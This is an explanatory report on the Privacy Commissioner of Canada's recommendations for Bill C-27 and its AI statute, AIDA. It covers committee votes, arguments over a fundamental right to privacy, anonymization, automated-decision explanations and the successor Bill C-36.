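# The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's positions on Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

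## What was Bill C-27, and what did the Privacy Commissioner ask Parliament to change?

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that would have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses and created its first statute on artificial intelligence. The government tabled it in June 2022, and a House of Commons committee worked on it through much of 2023 and 2024, but it died in January 2025. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada ("the Commissioner"), sent Parliament 15 recommendations for changing the bill. Many of them reappear in its successor, Bill C-36, which the government introduced in June 2026 and which deals only with privacy.

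### The regulator and its powers

Dufresne heads the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal privacy regulator. In the private sector, the OPC oversees compliance with the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which sets rules for how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. Under PIPEDA, the OPC receives complaints and reports of data breaches, investigates, and recommends what a company should do, but it cannot issue binding orders or impose fines.

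The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) comes closest to binding a company through a compliance agreement, in which the company voluntarily commits to fixing a practice. If the company breaks the agreement, the OPC can apply to a court for an order. In its submission on Bill C-27, the OPC (2023) called these agreements a very effective tool but argued that the lack of fines weakens the incentive to obey the law.

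### Three statutes in one bill

The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), Part 1 of the bill, would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy provisions. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Bill C-27 summary*, people could have asked a company to dispose of their information or move it to another organization, and the Commissioner could have ordered a company to stop collecting or using personal data. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to 5% of global revenue or $25 million, whichever was greater. Administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator or tribunal imposes without a criminal prosecution, would have had a lower maximum of 3% or $10 million. Businesses would have gained new exceptions to the consent requirement. In a speech reproduced on openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* page, Andy Fillmore, then parliamentary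 secretary to the industry minister, gave the example of using a customer's information to ship goods they had ordered.

Part 2 would have created the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal to hear appeals from the Commissioner's decisions and decide whether to impose the penalties he recommended. The department considered the tribunal a necessary check on his new powers, but Dufresne thought it would make cases slower and more expensive.

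Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It would mainly have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm and biased output. The original text left the criteria for "high-impact" largely to later regulations. An AI and Data Commissioner would have helped the industry minister monitor companies and order third-party audits. AIDA also contained criminal prohibitions, including bans on building AI systems with illegally obtained personal information and on making a system available if its use causes serious harm. By October 2024, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada was describing a wider law whose duties also applied to general-purpose AI systems (*Question Period Note*, 2024).

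In November 2022, New Democratic Party (NDP) MP Brian Masse argued that the three extensive pieces of legislation in Bill C-27 should have been separate bills. They stayed together, so a dispute over any one of them could delay the other two.

### From tabling to testimony

Bill C-27 was the government's second attempt to overhaul PIPEDA. The first, Bill C-11, was introduced in 2020 and died on 15 August 2021, when Parliament dissolved for an election. The government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, shortly before Dufresne took office, so he inherited both the bill and his office's long list of objections to Bill C-11.

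The bill passed second reading on 24 April 2023 and went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology ("the industry committee"). Dufresne sent the committee his submission two days later, and the OPC made it public in May. Hearings began in September. On the 28th, Dufresne called the bill "a step in the right direction" that "can and must go further" (Dufresne, 2023, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*). He also warned that his office would need proper funding for its new duties.

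François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, wrote to the committee on 3 October about the amendments his department was preparing. When Dufresne returned on 19 October, he said the minister "seems prepared to agree" with four of the 15 recommendations. He then highlighted five others that the letter had left unmet.

In an exchange on openparliament.ca, an opposition member of the committee complained that Champagne had offered less in writing than in person. Champagne had promised in testimony to propose amendments on minors and more flexibility in reaching compliance agreements. By the member's reading, he proposed no amendment on minors in the letter, and would change compliance agreements only to let them include financial terms.

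### The 15 recommendations

The table groups the recommendations under the Commissioner's three themes, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did in *OPC's 15 key recommendations on Bill C-27*. The last column shows where each one stood after the October 2023 exchange.

| No. | Recommendation | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| | *Privacy as a fundamental right* | |
| 1 | Recognize privacy as a fundamental right | Minister seemed ready to accept |
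| 2 | Protect children's privacy and best interests | Minister seemed ready to accept |
| 3 | Limit data handling to specific, explicit purposes | |
| 4 | Allow financial penalties for inappropriate purposes | Commissioner singled out |
| 5 | Let people have data disposed of despite a retention policy | |
| | *Privacy in support of the public interest, innovation and competitiveness* | |
| 6 | Require privacy by design, and privacy impact assessments for high-risk projects | Commissioner singled out |
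| 7 | Tighten the rules for de-identified and anonymized data | |
| 8 | Explain all automated decisions and profiling on request | Commissioner singled out |
| 9 | Limit the government's power to make exceptions by regulation | Commissioner singled out |
| 10 | Confine the research exception to scholarly research | |
| | *Privacy as an accelerator of trust* | |
| 11 | Let people act through authorized representatives | |
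| 12 | Make compliance agreements more flexible | Minister seemed ready to accept |
| 13 | Streamline review of the Commissioner's decisions | Commissioner singled out |
| 14 | Amend timelines, including those for reporting breaches | |
| 15 | Widen cooperation with other Canadian regulators | Minister seemed ready to accept |

In about a third of its recommendations, the OPC asked Parliament to keep something that PIPEDA or Bill C-11 already contained. PIPEDA requires organizations to specify their purposes explicitly. The CPPA dropped that requirement, and the OPC feared that companies would state purposes as vague as "improving customer experience". Bill C-11 had let companies disclose personal information without consent for "scholarly" study. Bill C-27 deleted the word "scholarly", which could have opened the exception to commercial research. Bill C-11 had also let people authorize anyone,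 in writing, to exercise their privacy rights for them. Businesses worried about fraud, and Bill C-27 dropped the provision. Dufresne wanted it back, with safeguards if necessary, because a disability or a language barrier can keep a person from complaining alone.

Other recommendations addressed loopholes in the new text. A company could have refused a request to dispose of data by pointing to its own retention schedule, however long. The OPC had already investigated a breach at an organization that held millions of documents in inactive accounts, with only ambiguous rules for how long to keep them. The OPC also worried that the federal cabinet could have used regulations to remove whole activities from the CPPA's reach, or to add new exceptions to consent without having to show that they were necessary. It argued that an activity exempt from consent should still be subject to the rest of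 the law.

Dufresne asked Parliament to require organizations to report a breach within seven calendar days of learning of it. PIPEDA requires them to report "as soon as feasible", and in the OPC's own caseload, on which he based the recommendation, 40% of reports arrive more than three months after the breach. By then, the people affected have gone months without a chance to protect themselves. He also objected to a rule that would have required his office to return records within ten days of a request, because forensic work on digital evidence can take longer and must start over if interrupted.

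Dufresne viewed the bill broadly favourably, even though he requested changes. He considered it better in many ways than both PIPEDA and Bill C-11, and he welcomed its order-making powers, its protections for minors and its longer list of violations that could lead to penalties. An appendix to the submission repeated 21 further proposals from the OPC's response to Bill C-11, including privacy rules for federal political parties and a right to contest automated decisions.

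Nearly all of this concerned the CPPA. None of the 15 recommendations would have rewritten an operative section of AIDA, although a few dealt with related matters, such as the request for privacy impact assessments (documented reviews of a project's risks to personal information) of high-impact AI systems. In his September testimony, Dufresne also commented briefly on how much AIDA left to regulations and asked that his office have a formal role in drafting them.

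### Clause by clause, April to September 2024

After the hearings, the committee began clause-by-clause study, when members vote on amendments to the text. The study opened on 8 April 2024 with a Conservative motion to hold meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Liberal and Bloc Québécois members suspected a delaying tactic, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The motion failed, and the chair, Joël Lightbound, called Clause 2.

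That clause contained the entire CPPA. The first amendment, a technical change to a reference to the bill's schedule, passed six to five, according to the minutes in the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* (2024) series. Lightbound congratulated members on "the first of 156 amendments on clause 2" (openparliament.ca).

Conservative member Brad Vis then moved a new preamble that included the words "fundamental right to privacy". Two days later, in the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2024), he described the committee as unanimous on that phrase. The argument was over a Liberal proposal to take out a reference to minors' "best interests", and Vis had met Dufresne the day before to prepare for it. By 15 April the committee had moved on to the CPPA's definitions, where the House of Commons minutes for 17 April, and those for 29 April and 22 May, give these results:

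| Date (2024) | Amendment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | "Anonymize": no reasonably foreseeable risk of identifying a person | Agreed, no recorded division |
| 17 April | French definition of "de-identify" | Agreed, 11–0 |
| 17 April | "Lawful authority", for disclosures to government | Agreed, 11–0 |
| 29 April | "Minor": a person under 18 | Agreed, 10–1 |
| 29 April | "Personal information" includes inferred information | Agreed, 11–0 |
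| 29 April | "Profiling" | Agreed, no recorded division |
| 22 May | "Sensitive" information | Agreed, 11–0 |
| 22 May | "Significant impact": meets criteria set by regulation | Agreed, 11–0 |
| From 22 May | Remove the Tribunal; let the Commissioner impose penalties | No vote |

The Commissioner got much of what he had asked for in these votes. The French definition of "de-identify" follows his proposed wording almost exactly. The definition of profiling is close to the European one he recommended as a model, and the changes on inferred information, sensitive information and lawful authority respond to requests in his appendix.

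He had less success with the definition of "anonymize". Members removed a reference to "generally accepted best practices", as he had asked, but they also dropped the flat requirement that no individual be identifiable and substituted a test of foreseeable risk. He also wanted the phrase "significant impact" removed from the right to an explanation, but the committee kept it and left its meaning to regulation.

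The study then stalled. On 22 May, Ryan Williams, a Conservative, moved to delete the Tribunal and give the Commissioner the power to impose penalties himself, a version of the alternative Dufresne had proposed. Members debated this on 27 May, at the next meeting, and again on 26 September, when they were still on Clause 2, but did not vote at any of these meetings.

Champagne had publicly accused the opposition of slowing the bill. Conservative Rick Perkins responded with a motion, reproduced in the House of Commons minutes for 26 September, alleging that Liberal members had filibustered five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to block amendments the Commissioner had recommended. He withdrew the motion after debate. The minutes don't establish who was stalling, but they show that other business took up some of the time, including disputes over a federal technology fund and subsidies for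 electric-vehicle batteries.

The committee had agreed on 23 September to resume studying the bill on 21 October and continue until it finished, unless it decided otherwise. On 21 November it confirmed that the study would stay on hold until at least February 2025, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*, with the parties still divided over the Tribunal. Prorogation in January ended the session, and the bill died before the committee had reached AIDA.

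### Bill C-36

Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, almost exactly four years after Bill C-27. It is the Liberal government's third attempt to update PIPEDA (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*, 2026). The bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It contains no AI statute and no Tribunal, and the law firm Gowling WLG believes the government deliberately separated privacy from AI regulation. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*, Dufresne (2026) welcomed the bill's adoption of many of his recommendations and noted that it would transfer his private-sector role to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. The bill had not passed by 19 September 2026, when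 Rijo (2026) wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that its outcome would be decided in the fall session.

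## What would calling privacy a fundamental right have changed?

Bill C-27 already mentioned a right to privacy in its French preamble ("droit à la vie privée") and in both language versions of section 5 of the CPPA, the purpose clause that guides how courts read the rest of the statute. The English preamble instead described the protection of privacy "interests" as essential to people's autonomy and dignity. Dufresne's first recommendation was to write "fundamental right to privacy" in both the preamble and section 5, and to add "fondamental" to the French.

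Another weakness of the preamble was that it belonged to Bill C-27 itself, so the three statutes inside the bill (the CPPA, the Tribunal's statute and AIDA) would each have become law without one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wanted Parliament to copy the text into all three so that later readers would not overlook it.

The OPC cited Supreme Court of Canada rulings that laws protecting people's control over their information are "quasi-constitutional". These are ordinary statutes, but courts interpret them generously because the rights they protect are important. The OPC also cited international human rights instruments and a November 2022 report in which the House of Commons ethics committee recommended the same change after studying the federal police's device-investigation tools. The OPC expected that companies could nearly always pursue commercial aims while protecting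 privacy, but it wanted privacy to prevail where the two unavoidably conflicted.

The wording needed care for a constitutional reason. According to a legal opinion on Bill C-11 published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), a federal law based on Parliament's general power over trade must address a national economic concern, and protecting privacy does not qualify by itself. This helps to explain why section 5 mentioned commerce. In the OPC's view, adding "fundamental" would not have endangered the CPPA's validity.

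### The "and" in section 5

The minister accepted the word "fundamental" in his October 2023 letter. When the government released its draft amendments, the law firm Dentons reported that they recognized the fundamental right in both the preamble and section 5. By then the argument was about the rest of the sentence in section 5, which used "and" to join "the right of privacy of individuals" to "the need of organizations to collect, use or disclose personal information".

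Conservative MP Rick Perkins thought this made the two equal, whatever adjective came before "right". He put the point to Mark Schaan, a senior industry department official, on 17 October (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 089*, 2023). Schaan replied that the law would have to respect both, but that business needs could not be met "at the expense of the fundamental right". Perkins pointed out that nobody was proposing to add those words. Schaan then relied on the end of the clause, which limited organizations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. He read "and" to mean that a company had to pass both tests.

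Two days later Perkins asked Dufresne whether an individual's privacy should be more important than a business's ability to use the data. "It should be," Dufresne answered, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 090* (2023). He accepted that organizations' needs should also be considered, but he thought the words "fundamental right" would signal to courts, and to his own office, that privacy should prevail in a clear conflict. He also agreed with Perkins that the purpose clause mattered more than the preamble, which courts consult mainly when a provision is ambiguous. The Federal Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of purpose clauses in a case about Google and PIPEDA.

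Perkins was right that section 5 contained no rule for resolving a conflict. Dufresne was counting on judges to infer one from the word "fundamental". They might well have done so, since the Supreme Court already treats privacy statutes as quasi-constitutional, but then the amendment would mostly have confirmed what courts were already doing.

### Therrien and section 12

Daniel Therrien, Dufresne's predecessor as Commissioner, agreed with where the new wording had been added but thought it should appear in more places. On 24 October he told the committee that the balancing actually happens in section 12, the appropriate purposes rule. Under that rule, a company could handle personal information only in ways and for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the individual had consented. The section listed factors for deciding what is appropriate that companies,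 the Commissioner and courts would have had to apply case by case.

In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 091* (2023), Therrien objected that the list favoured business. It referred to "business needs" but never to privacy as a right. It treated privacy as a loss to be reduced if the company could reach its goal in a less intrusive way at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. Tech Newsday's *Fundamental privacy rights of Canadian should trump business rights in conflicts* reported that he wanted the individual's fundamental right to privacy to be one of the factors. He also wanted fines for breaking the rule, because he thought recognition of the right would be "a pious wish" without them.

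This seems to explain the problem better than the argument over "and" does. A purpose clause influences how a judge reads section 12, but a judge who has a list of factors will start with the list. Dufresne's own, more modest proposal for section 12 was to make the list open-ended by adding "any other relevant factors", because PIPEDA has no fixed list and the OPC and courts have developed the factors over time. That would have allowed a court to weigh the fundamental right under section 12 without requiring it to.

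Perkins also worried about the bill's "legitimate interest" exception, which would have let companies use data without consent when their interest outweighed any adverse effect on the individual. Therrien did not think the exception was incompatible with a fundamental right to privacy; European law has both. But he thought it would be a problem if Parliament left section 12 unchanged.

### The case for keeping a balance

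Éloïse Gratton, a lawyer at Borden Ladner Gervais who advises large companies, testified at the same meeting as Therrien. She argued that privacy law already relies too heavily on consent. People do not read the long, complicated policies they receive, so requiring consent more often may not give them more control. She preferred to require consent only in situations that need it. In other situations, companies would have to assess and document the risks, and would face penalties if they got it wrong. She cited European cookie banners, which people click through without understanding and which European authorities were reconsidering after five years.

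She also thought parts of the bill would obstruct useful work. The legitimate interest exception was narrower than Europe's, and the bill gave companies no real flexibility to collect personal information from public websites without consent, even for data-intensive products that might benefit society. David Fraser, another privacy lawyer, went further and said PIPEDA "works pretty well as it is".

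These are serious objections to some of the bill's detailed rules, but not really to recommendation 1. Gratton said that three of her four proposals would bring the CPPA closer to European or Quebec law. Both regimes explicitly recognize privacy as a fundamental right, as Dufresne had told the committee the week before. A legislature can evidently adopt the phrase and still give businesses room to use data, so most of the practical consequences depend on the other provisions.

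### Children's interests

The CPPA would have classified minors' information as sensitive, which would have affected what form of consent a company needed, how long it could keep the data and how securely it had to store it. The OPC welcomed this but did not think it would necessarily stop a company from using a child's data for targeted advertising, or from nudging children to turn off their privacy settings. Since the bill had no outright bans on such uses, Dufresne wanted the preamble to require respect for "children's privacy and the best interests of the child". Because the preamble covered the whole bill, this would have applied to AI systems under AIDA too.

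On 19 October, Dufresne said that the minister, Champagne, proposed to go beyond the preamble and also add the "special situation" of children to section 12. Dufresne supported this. The location was better than in his own proposal, since section 12 is a binding rule, but the wording was weaker. A company can consider a child's special situation and still decide that its own purpose matters more, whereas "best interests" at least identifies whose welfare the decision should serve.

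Fraser pointed out that the original bill did not define "minor". Because the age of majority varies by province, a national company would have needed different rules for different customers. He suggested a single age of 18 and a presumption that parents decide for children under 13. He also wanted businesses that serve the general public, such as car dealerships, to be able to assume that their customers are adults. Otherwise they might have to verify everyone's age, which would mean collecting more personal information.

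### Anonymized data

Recommendation 7 concerned de-identifying and anonymizing data. A company de-identifies information by removing direct identifiers such as names, although someone might still work out who it describes. To anonymize information, the company must alter it enough that nobody can be identified. The difference matters because the CPPA would not have applied to anonymized data.

During the pandemic, the telecom company Telus supplied data on people's movements to the Public Health Agency of Canada. The OPC investigated and found that the agency had not received identifiable information, so the consent rules did not apply. Adam Kardash, a lawyer who acted in that investigation, told the committee that the outcome would be the same under the definition he was proposing.

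Dufresne wanted companies to match their safeguards for de-identified data to the risk of re-identification, and he wanted the bill to state clearly that this data remained personal information. He objected to the bill's reference to "generally accepted best practices" for anonymizing data because it did not explain who had to accept them. He feared that a company could adopt a technique that some experts promote but that is too weak for its particular dataset.

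Kardash and Khaled El Emam, a University of Ottawa professor, represented the Canadian Anonymization Network, a group of organizations that hold large datasets. They thought the definition was already too strict. The bill required that "no individual can be identified", and El Emam, who works on anonymizing health data for research, said that no method can reduce the risk of identification to zero. Specialists can make it very small by changing the data and restricting what recipients do with it. The network wanted to keep the reference to best practices and add a test of "reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances". It cited at least 12 Canadian statutes with similar tests, including Quebec's.

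El Emam's point about zero risk is hard to answer, and a standard that nobody can meet might discourage companies from anonymizing data at all. But that point does not justify keeping "best practices", the wording the Commissioner wanted to delete. The committee's 2024 amendment gave each side the change it had asked for.

### Exceptions to consent

Section 18 would have let companies collect and use information without consent for certain business activities, if a reasonable person would expect it and the purpose was not to influence the individual's behaviour. The list covered activities "necessary" to provide a product the person had requested, secure the company's systems or keep a product safe. It also covered "any other prescribed activity", meaning anything the cabinet added by regulation, with no requirement that the activity be necessary.

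Dufresne worried that if the cabinet used this power to add something as broad as "improve our services", he and the courts would have to apply it. "I am bound by that list," he told the committee. He did not accuse the government of planning to abuse the power, but he proposed requiring that every added activity be necessary for a specific purpose. The stronger purpose clause in recommendation 1 would not have let him ignore an exception that the cabinet had validly made.

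The research exception raised a similar problem. Section 35 covered disclosures for "study or research", and Dufresne wanted to restore the word "scholarly" because universities work under ethics rules that commercial researchers may not have. The broader wording could also have undermined section 39, which allowed disclosures to government bodies only for "socially beneficial purposes". A company might have avoided that limit by calling the same disclosure research. Quebec permits research disclosures without consent only after an assessment shows that the public interest outweighs the effect on the individual.

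Gratton instead wanted to broaden section 39, which allowed companies to share de-identified data with public bodies such as hospitals and universities. She thought they should also be able to share it with other companies for the same beneficial purposes, subject to a risk assessment that the Commissioner could review, contracts with minimum security terms, and other safeguards. With these safeguards, her version might protect people better than the word "scholarly" alone, which limits the purpose of a disclosure but does not require anyone to examine its risks.

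### A retailer refuses to delete

Suppose a retailer's app records what customers buy and where they are when they open it. The stated purpose is "improving customer experience", and the retailer's policy is to keep the records for ten years. After two years, an adult customer who otherwise qualifies for deletion asks the retailer to erase her records.

Under the bill as drafted, the stated purpose would probably have been acceptable, because section 13 did not require purposes to be specific and explicit. The retailer could later have found new uses for the location records and argued that these also improved customer experience. The Commissioner could still have investigated whether the collection was appropriate under section 12, and ordered the company to stop if it was not. But the retailer could have refused the customer's deletion request under paragraph 55(2)(f) by telling her that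 it would dispose of the records in eight years, leaving them exposed to a data breach until then.

Under Dufresne's amendments, the retailer would have had to state a narrower purpose, such as recommending products based on past purchases. Collecting location data would then have been much harder to justify. The amendments would also have removed paragraph 55(2)(f), so the retailer would have had to erase the records unless another ground for refusal applied. Dufresne told the committee that he had not seen a comparable retention exception in other countries' laws. Even in the original bill, the exception did not apply to minors, so a 15-year-old customer could have had the records erased even if an adult's request was refused.

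The word "fundamental" would have made little difference to the refusal, because paragraph 55(2)(f) was clear and a purpose clause is mainly useful when a provision is ambiguous. The word could have mattered more to the section 12 question of whether a reasonable person would accept location tracking in exchange for better recommendations.

### The wording in Bill C-36

The purpose clause of Bill C-36 includes the word "fundamental", as Dufresne wanted. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that "the right of privacy" in Bill C-27 had become "the fundamental right of privacy". But Perkins's question about priority remains. In its August 2026 statement on the bill's compatibility with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the government still describes the law as one that "balances individuals' interests" in protecting their information with organizations' needs (Department of Justice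 Canada, *Bill C-36*, 2026).

The regulator would have to do some of that balancing explicitly. According to Gowling WLG, section 86 lists factors that the new Commission must consider when it uses its powers, including the best interests of children, economic growth, competition, innovation and Canada's trade obligations. This puts "best interests" in the body of the statute, which is more than Dufresne requested in 2023, but section 86 applies to the regulator and not to the companies that design products for children. The bill also defines a child as anyone under 18 and treats children's information as sensitive.

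A person could require a company to dispose of information that it handled illegally, that it no longer needs for a requested service, or for which the person has withdrawn consent. The law firm Blakes gives several grounds on which a company could refuse the last two kinds of request, including a legal duty to keep the data and a request made in bad faith. Its examples don't include a retention schedule, but the list is incomplete, so the retailer's excuse might still work.

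A company could also comply without erasing anything, because disposal includes anonymization, as privacylawyer.ca's *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026) notes. The bill's definition of "anonymize" uses the test of foreseeable risk without the reference to best practices. The retailer could therefore keep a customer's purchase history indefinitely if it altered the records enough to meet that test. The list of business activities exempt from consent still ends with "any other prescribed activity", with no requirement of necessity.

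The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues that the deletion right and the protections for children mostly restate what federal law has required for 25 years. This is partly true of deletion. PIPEDA already lets people withdraw consent and allows companies to keep information only as long as they reasonably need it, which implies a duty to delete. Bill C-36 would make deletion an explicit right that customers can invoke directly.

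## What did the Commissioner want for artificial intelligence?

AIDA would have required companies to look for several kinds of harm from high-impact AI systems, but not loss of privacy. Dufresne's main request on AI was to fix this omission by adding to the privacy law, the CPPA, rather than by changing AIDA's wording.

### AIDA's definition of harm

Section 8 of AIDA required anyone responsible for a high-impact system to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of "harm or biased output". The bill defined harm as "physical or psychological harm to an individual", damage to an individual's property, or economic loss. According to the law firm BLG (2022), a company also had to notify the minister if a high-impact system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm of one of these types.

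Some privacy violations would have met AIDA's definition of harm. For example, a person whose medical records leaked could lose a job or suffer severe distress. But a system that simply obtained far more information about people than it needed would not have met the definition until someone could show an injury or a loss. On 19 October, Dufresne told the industry committee that companies would carry out "proactive risk assessments for non-privacy harms but not for privacy harms".

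He supported the point with a September 2023 report on generative AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had asked the G7 countries' digital ministers about its main risks and benefits. By his account, the ministers ranked disinformation first among the risks and privacy third, with copyright also in the top three. Their answers make the omission look odd, since Canada is in the G7 and AIDA was a Canadian government bill, though a survey of ministers doesn't measure how often AI systems violate privacy.

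AIDA's definition of harm did not include adverse effects on fundamental rights. The EU's draft AI Act, still under negotiation at the time, included them among the factors for deciding whether a system was high-risk, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Issue Sheets on the Study of Bill C-27* (2023), the briefing notes for Dufresne's October appearance.

Dufresne did not ask Parliament to add privacy to that definition. His office understood that the government had not designed AIDA to deal with privacy, because the CPPA would apply to any personal information in an AI system. The OPC was already applying PIPEDA to personal information in AI systems. In May 2023, it had joined the Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta regulators in investigating OpenAI's ChatGPT, including whether the company had valid consent to use people's information.

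A duty in the CPPA would also have covered risky projects that involve no AI, and it would not have depended on AIDA becoming law.

### Privacy impact assessments

In Recommendation 6, Dufresne asked Parliament to require privacy by design, which means building privacy protections into a product from the earliest stages. The House of Commons ethics committee had recommended this in 2018 and again in May 2022. Dufresne also wanted companies to carry out a privacy impact assessment before starting or changing a high-risk project.

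His examples were AI systems that help decide who gets a job offer or a loan, who pays more for insurance, and who is suspected of wrongdoing. He also included projects that use sensitive information. He did not want to require an assessment for every activity, because the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) thought this could overburden small and medium-sized businesses. Regulations or OPC guidance would have set out what an assessment must contain.

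The CPPA would already have required companies to have a privacy management program, but Dufresne thought they needed a more targeted tool, the privacy impact assessment. He compared these assessments to the safety checks before a plane takes off. Only a Treasury Board policy requires them in the federal government, and he said departments often complete them late.

Dufresne also thought a legal duty would help well-intentioned managers. In an OECD survey on international trade, business leaders and legal experts said it was sometimes hard to know where to spend money when an investment brought no clear legal benefit. A manager who can point to a statute can more easily persuade shareholders. Bloc Québécois member Sébastien Lemire asked about going further by making companies test new programs in an enclosed environment, or "sandbox", before releasing them. Dufresne liked sandboxes, which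 his British counterparts already used, but the bill did not set one up, and his office would have needed money to run it.

Assessments matter most where a company doesn't need consent. People who don't know that an AI system is processing their information can't object, so the company's own assessment may be the only check before something goes wrong.

European and Quebec law already went at least as far as Dufresne's proposal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Quebec's requirement is broader than his proposal and covers any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system that handles personal information.

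Most of the committee members who raised the concerns of business were Liberals. Tony Van Bynen asked whether the bill's obligations would put small companies at a disadvantage. Dufresne replied that his office could offer guidance and that small companies could join certification programs and codes of practice. Ryan Turnbull worried that strict rules might stifle useful innovation. Dufresne agreed that the law had to support innovation, but argued that strong protection also helps Canadian companies trade with Europe, which recognizes Canada's privacy law as adequate.

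These objections were more to the bill's overall burden than to impact assessments. Gratton herself had proposed documented risk assessments in return for fewer consent requirements. The disagreement with Dufresne was mainly about whether assessments should replace some consent requirements or be added to them.

### Explaining automated decisions

The CPPA's transparency rules applied to "automated decision systems". According to the law firm Fasken's comparison of the 2020 and 2022 bills, this meant technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, using anything from fixed rules to a neural network. A loan officer who makes the final decision after looking at a computer-generated score would therefore be using one.

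Bill C-27 would have required a company using such a system to publish a general account of how it used the system to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a "significant impact" on people. The company would also have had to explain a particular prediction, recommendation or decision to the person concerned on request. Bill C-27 extended the "significant impact" threshold to these explanations, whereas Bill C-11 had applied it only to the general account.

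Recommendation 8 would have removed the threshold for explanations. Dufresne accepted the threshold for the general account, where he thought it struck a fair balance between transparency and the work of complying. But the OPC expected that applying it to explanations would exclude online advertising and personalized news feeds. Dufresne also told the committee that the threshold would create "debates" about which decisions counted.

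Liberal member Iqwinder Gaheer described talking to a friend about a product, walking into another room and seeing an advertisement for it on his computer. Dufresne called this a perfect example of something a person should be able to ask about.

He also wanted the law to mention profiling. Under the GDPR, profiling is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their health, finances or reliability. Quebec and California define it in almost the same way. The OPC accepted that the CPPA might already cover profiling as a kind of prediction or recommendation, but it feared that data brokers, who sell information about people who have often never heard of them, could exploit the ambiguity. The committee agreed on a definition of profiling in 2024, but the bill died before members decided whether to change the duty to explain.

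The duty to explain in recommendation 8 would be a burden for companies that make huge numbers of minor predictions. Dufresne thought guidance from his office could make the duty workable, though he did not tell the committee how detailed an explanation of a single advertisement would have to be.

Other laws limit the burden in different ways. Quebec's law has no "significant impact" threshold, but its duty to explain covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommendation systems, even when the effects on users are small. The largest platforms must also let people opt out of recommendations based on profiling.

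The European approach seems better than Dufresne's for news feeds. Publishing one description takes less work than replying to thousands of people individually, and it reaches people who would never think to ask.

### A loan refusal and a news feed

If a lender's AI system had turned down an applicant partly because of a profile the lender bought from a data broker, the refusal would almost certainly have counted as a significant impact under the bill as drafted. The lender would have had to publish a general account of the system and, if the applicant asked, explain the refusal.

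Recommendation 8 would have added little to her rights against the lender but more to her rights against the broker, which would have had to explain the profile on request even if the profile alone had no significant impact on her. To make that request, she would first have had to find out that the broker existed.

Recommendation 6 would have changed more, because it would have made the lender consider, before using the system, whether it needed the broker's data, how long to keep it and how to protect it. If the regulations had classed lending systems as high-impact, AIDA would have required the lender to check for biased refusals, but not to carry out this privacy review.

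Suppose a news app ranks articles according to what it infers about each reader's politics. As drafted, the bill probably would not have required the app to publish a general account or explain its recommendations. With Dufresne's amendments, a reader could have asked why the app recommended a particular article. The app might also have needed an impact assessment, since political opinions are arguably sensitive. But it might not have had to publish a general account, because he proposed keeping the "significant impact" threshold for that requirement.

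### The right to contest a decision

Even if Parliament had adopted all 15 recommendations, the loan applicant could not have insisted that a human reconsider her case. The OPC asked for a right to contest automated decisions only in its appendix.

The OPC made a strong case in its briefing notes for a right to human review of automated decisions. An automated decision can rest on inaccurate data, reflect bias or produce a result that a human would consider inappropriate. The CPPA would have let people withdraw consent, but that is an all-or-nothing choice, because a loan applicant who stops the lender from using her data probably won't get the loan. The GDPR and Quebec's law both provide for human review in certain circumstances, and the federal government's own Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires human involvement in higher-risk decisions.

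Dufresne nevertheless left the right to contest out of his opening statements on 28 September and 19 October, and he did not raise it in his answers at the second meeting. This is hard to reconcile with his examples. A person refused a job or a loan because of a mistaken record needs an explanation to discover the mistake, and then someone with the authority to correct the result.

The appendix also proposed that companies keep records that make automated decisions traceable. These records would have supported the right to an explanation, since a company can't easily explain a months-old decision without a record of the data and the system it used.

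### What he said about AIDA itself

In his September statement, which openparliament.ca reproduces, Dufresne welcomed AIDA as a chance for Canada to be among the first countries to regulate AI. But he criticized it for letting the government define key parts of the law by regulation. These included the criteria for a high-impact system and the rules for anonymizing data and using it afterwards. The government could also have decided what justified an otherwise discriminatory decision, which would then not count as "biased output".

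Because these choices could affect privacy, he asked for a formal mechanism for consulting his office while officials drafted the regulations. The request was modest because the government could still have adopted a definition that his office had warned was too narrow.

In his October 2023 letter, Champagne proposed to specify classes of high-impact systems and to create separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The OPC described the proposals in its briefing notes as "generally positive" but found it difficult to comment in detail without the legal text. It also noted that the accountability framework AIDA would require companies to prepare would partly duplicate the privacy management program the CPPA would require.

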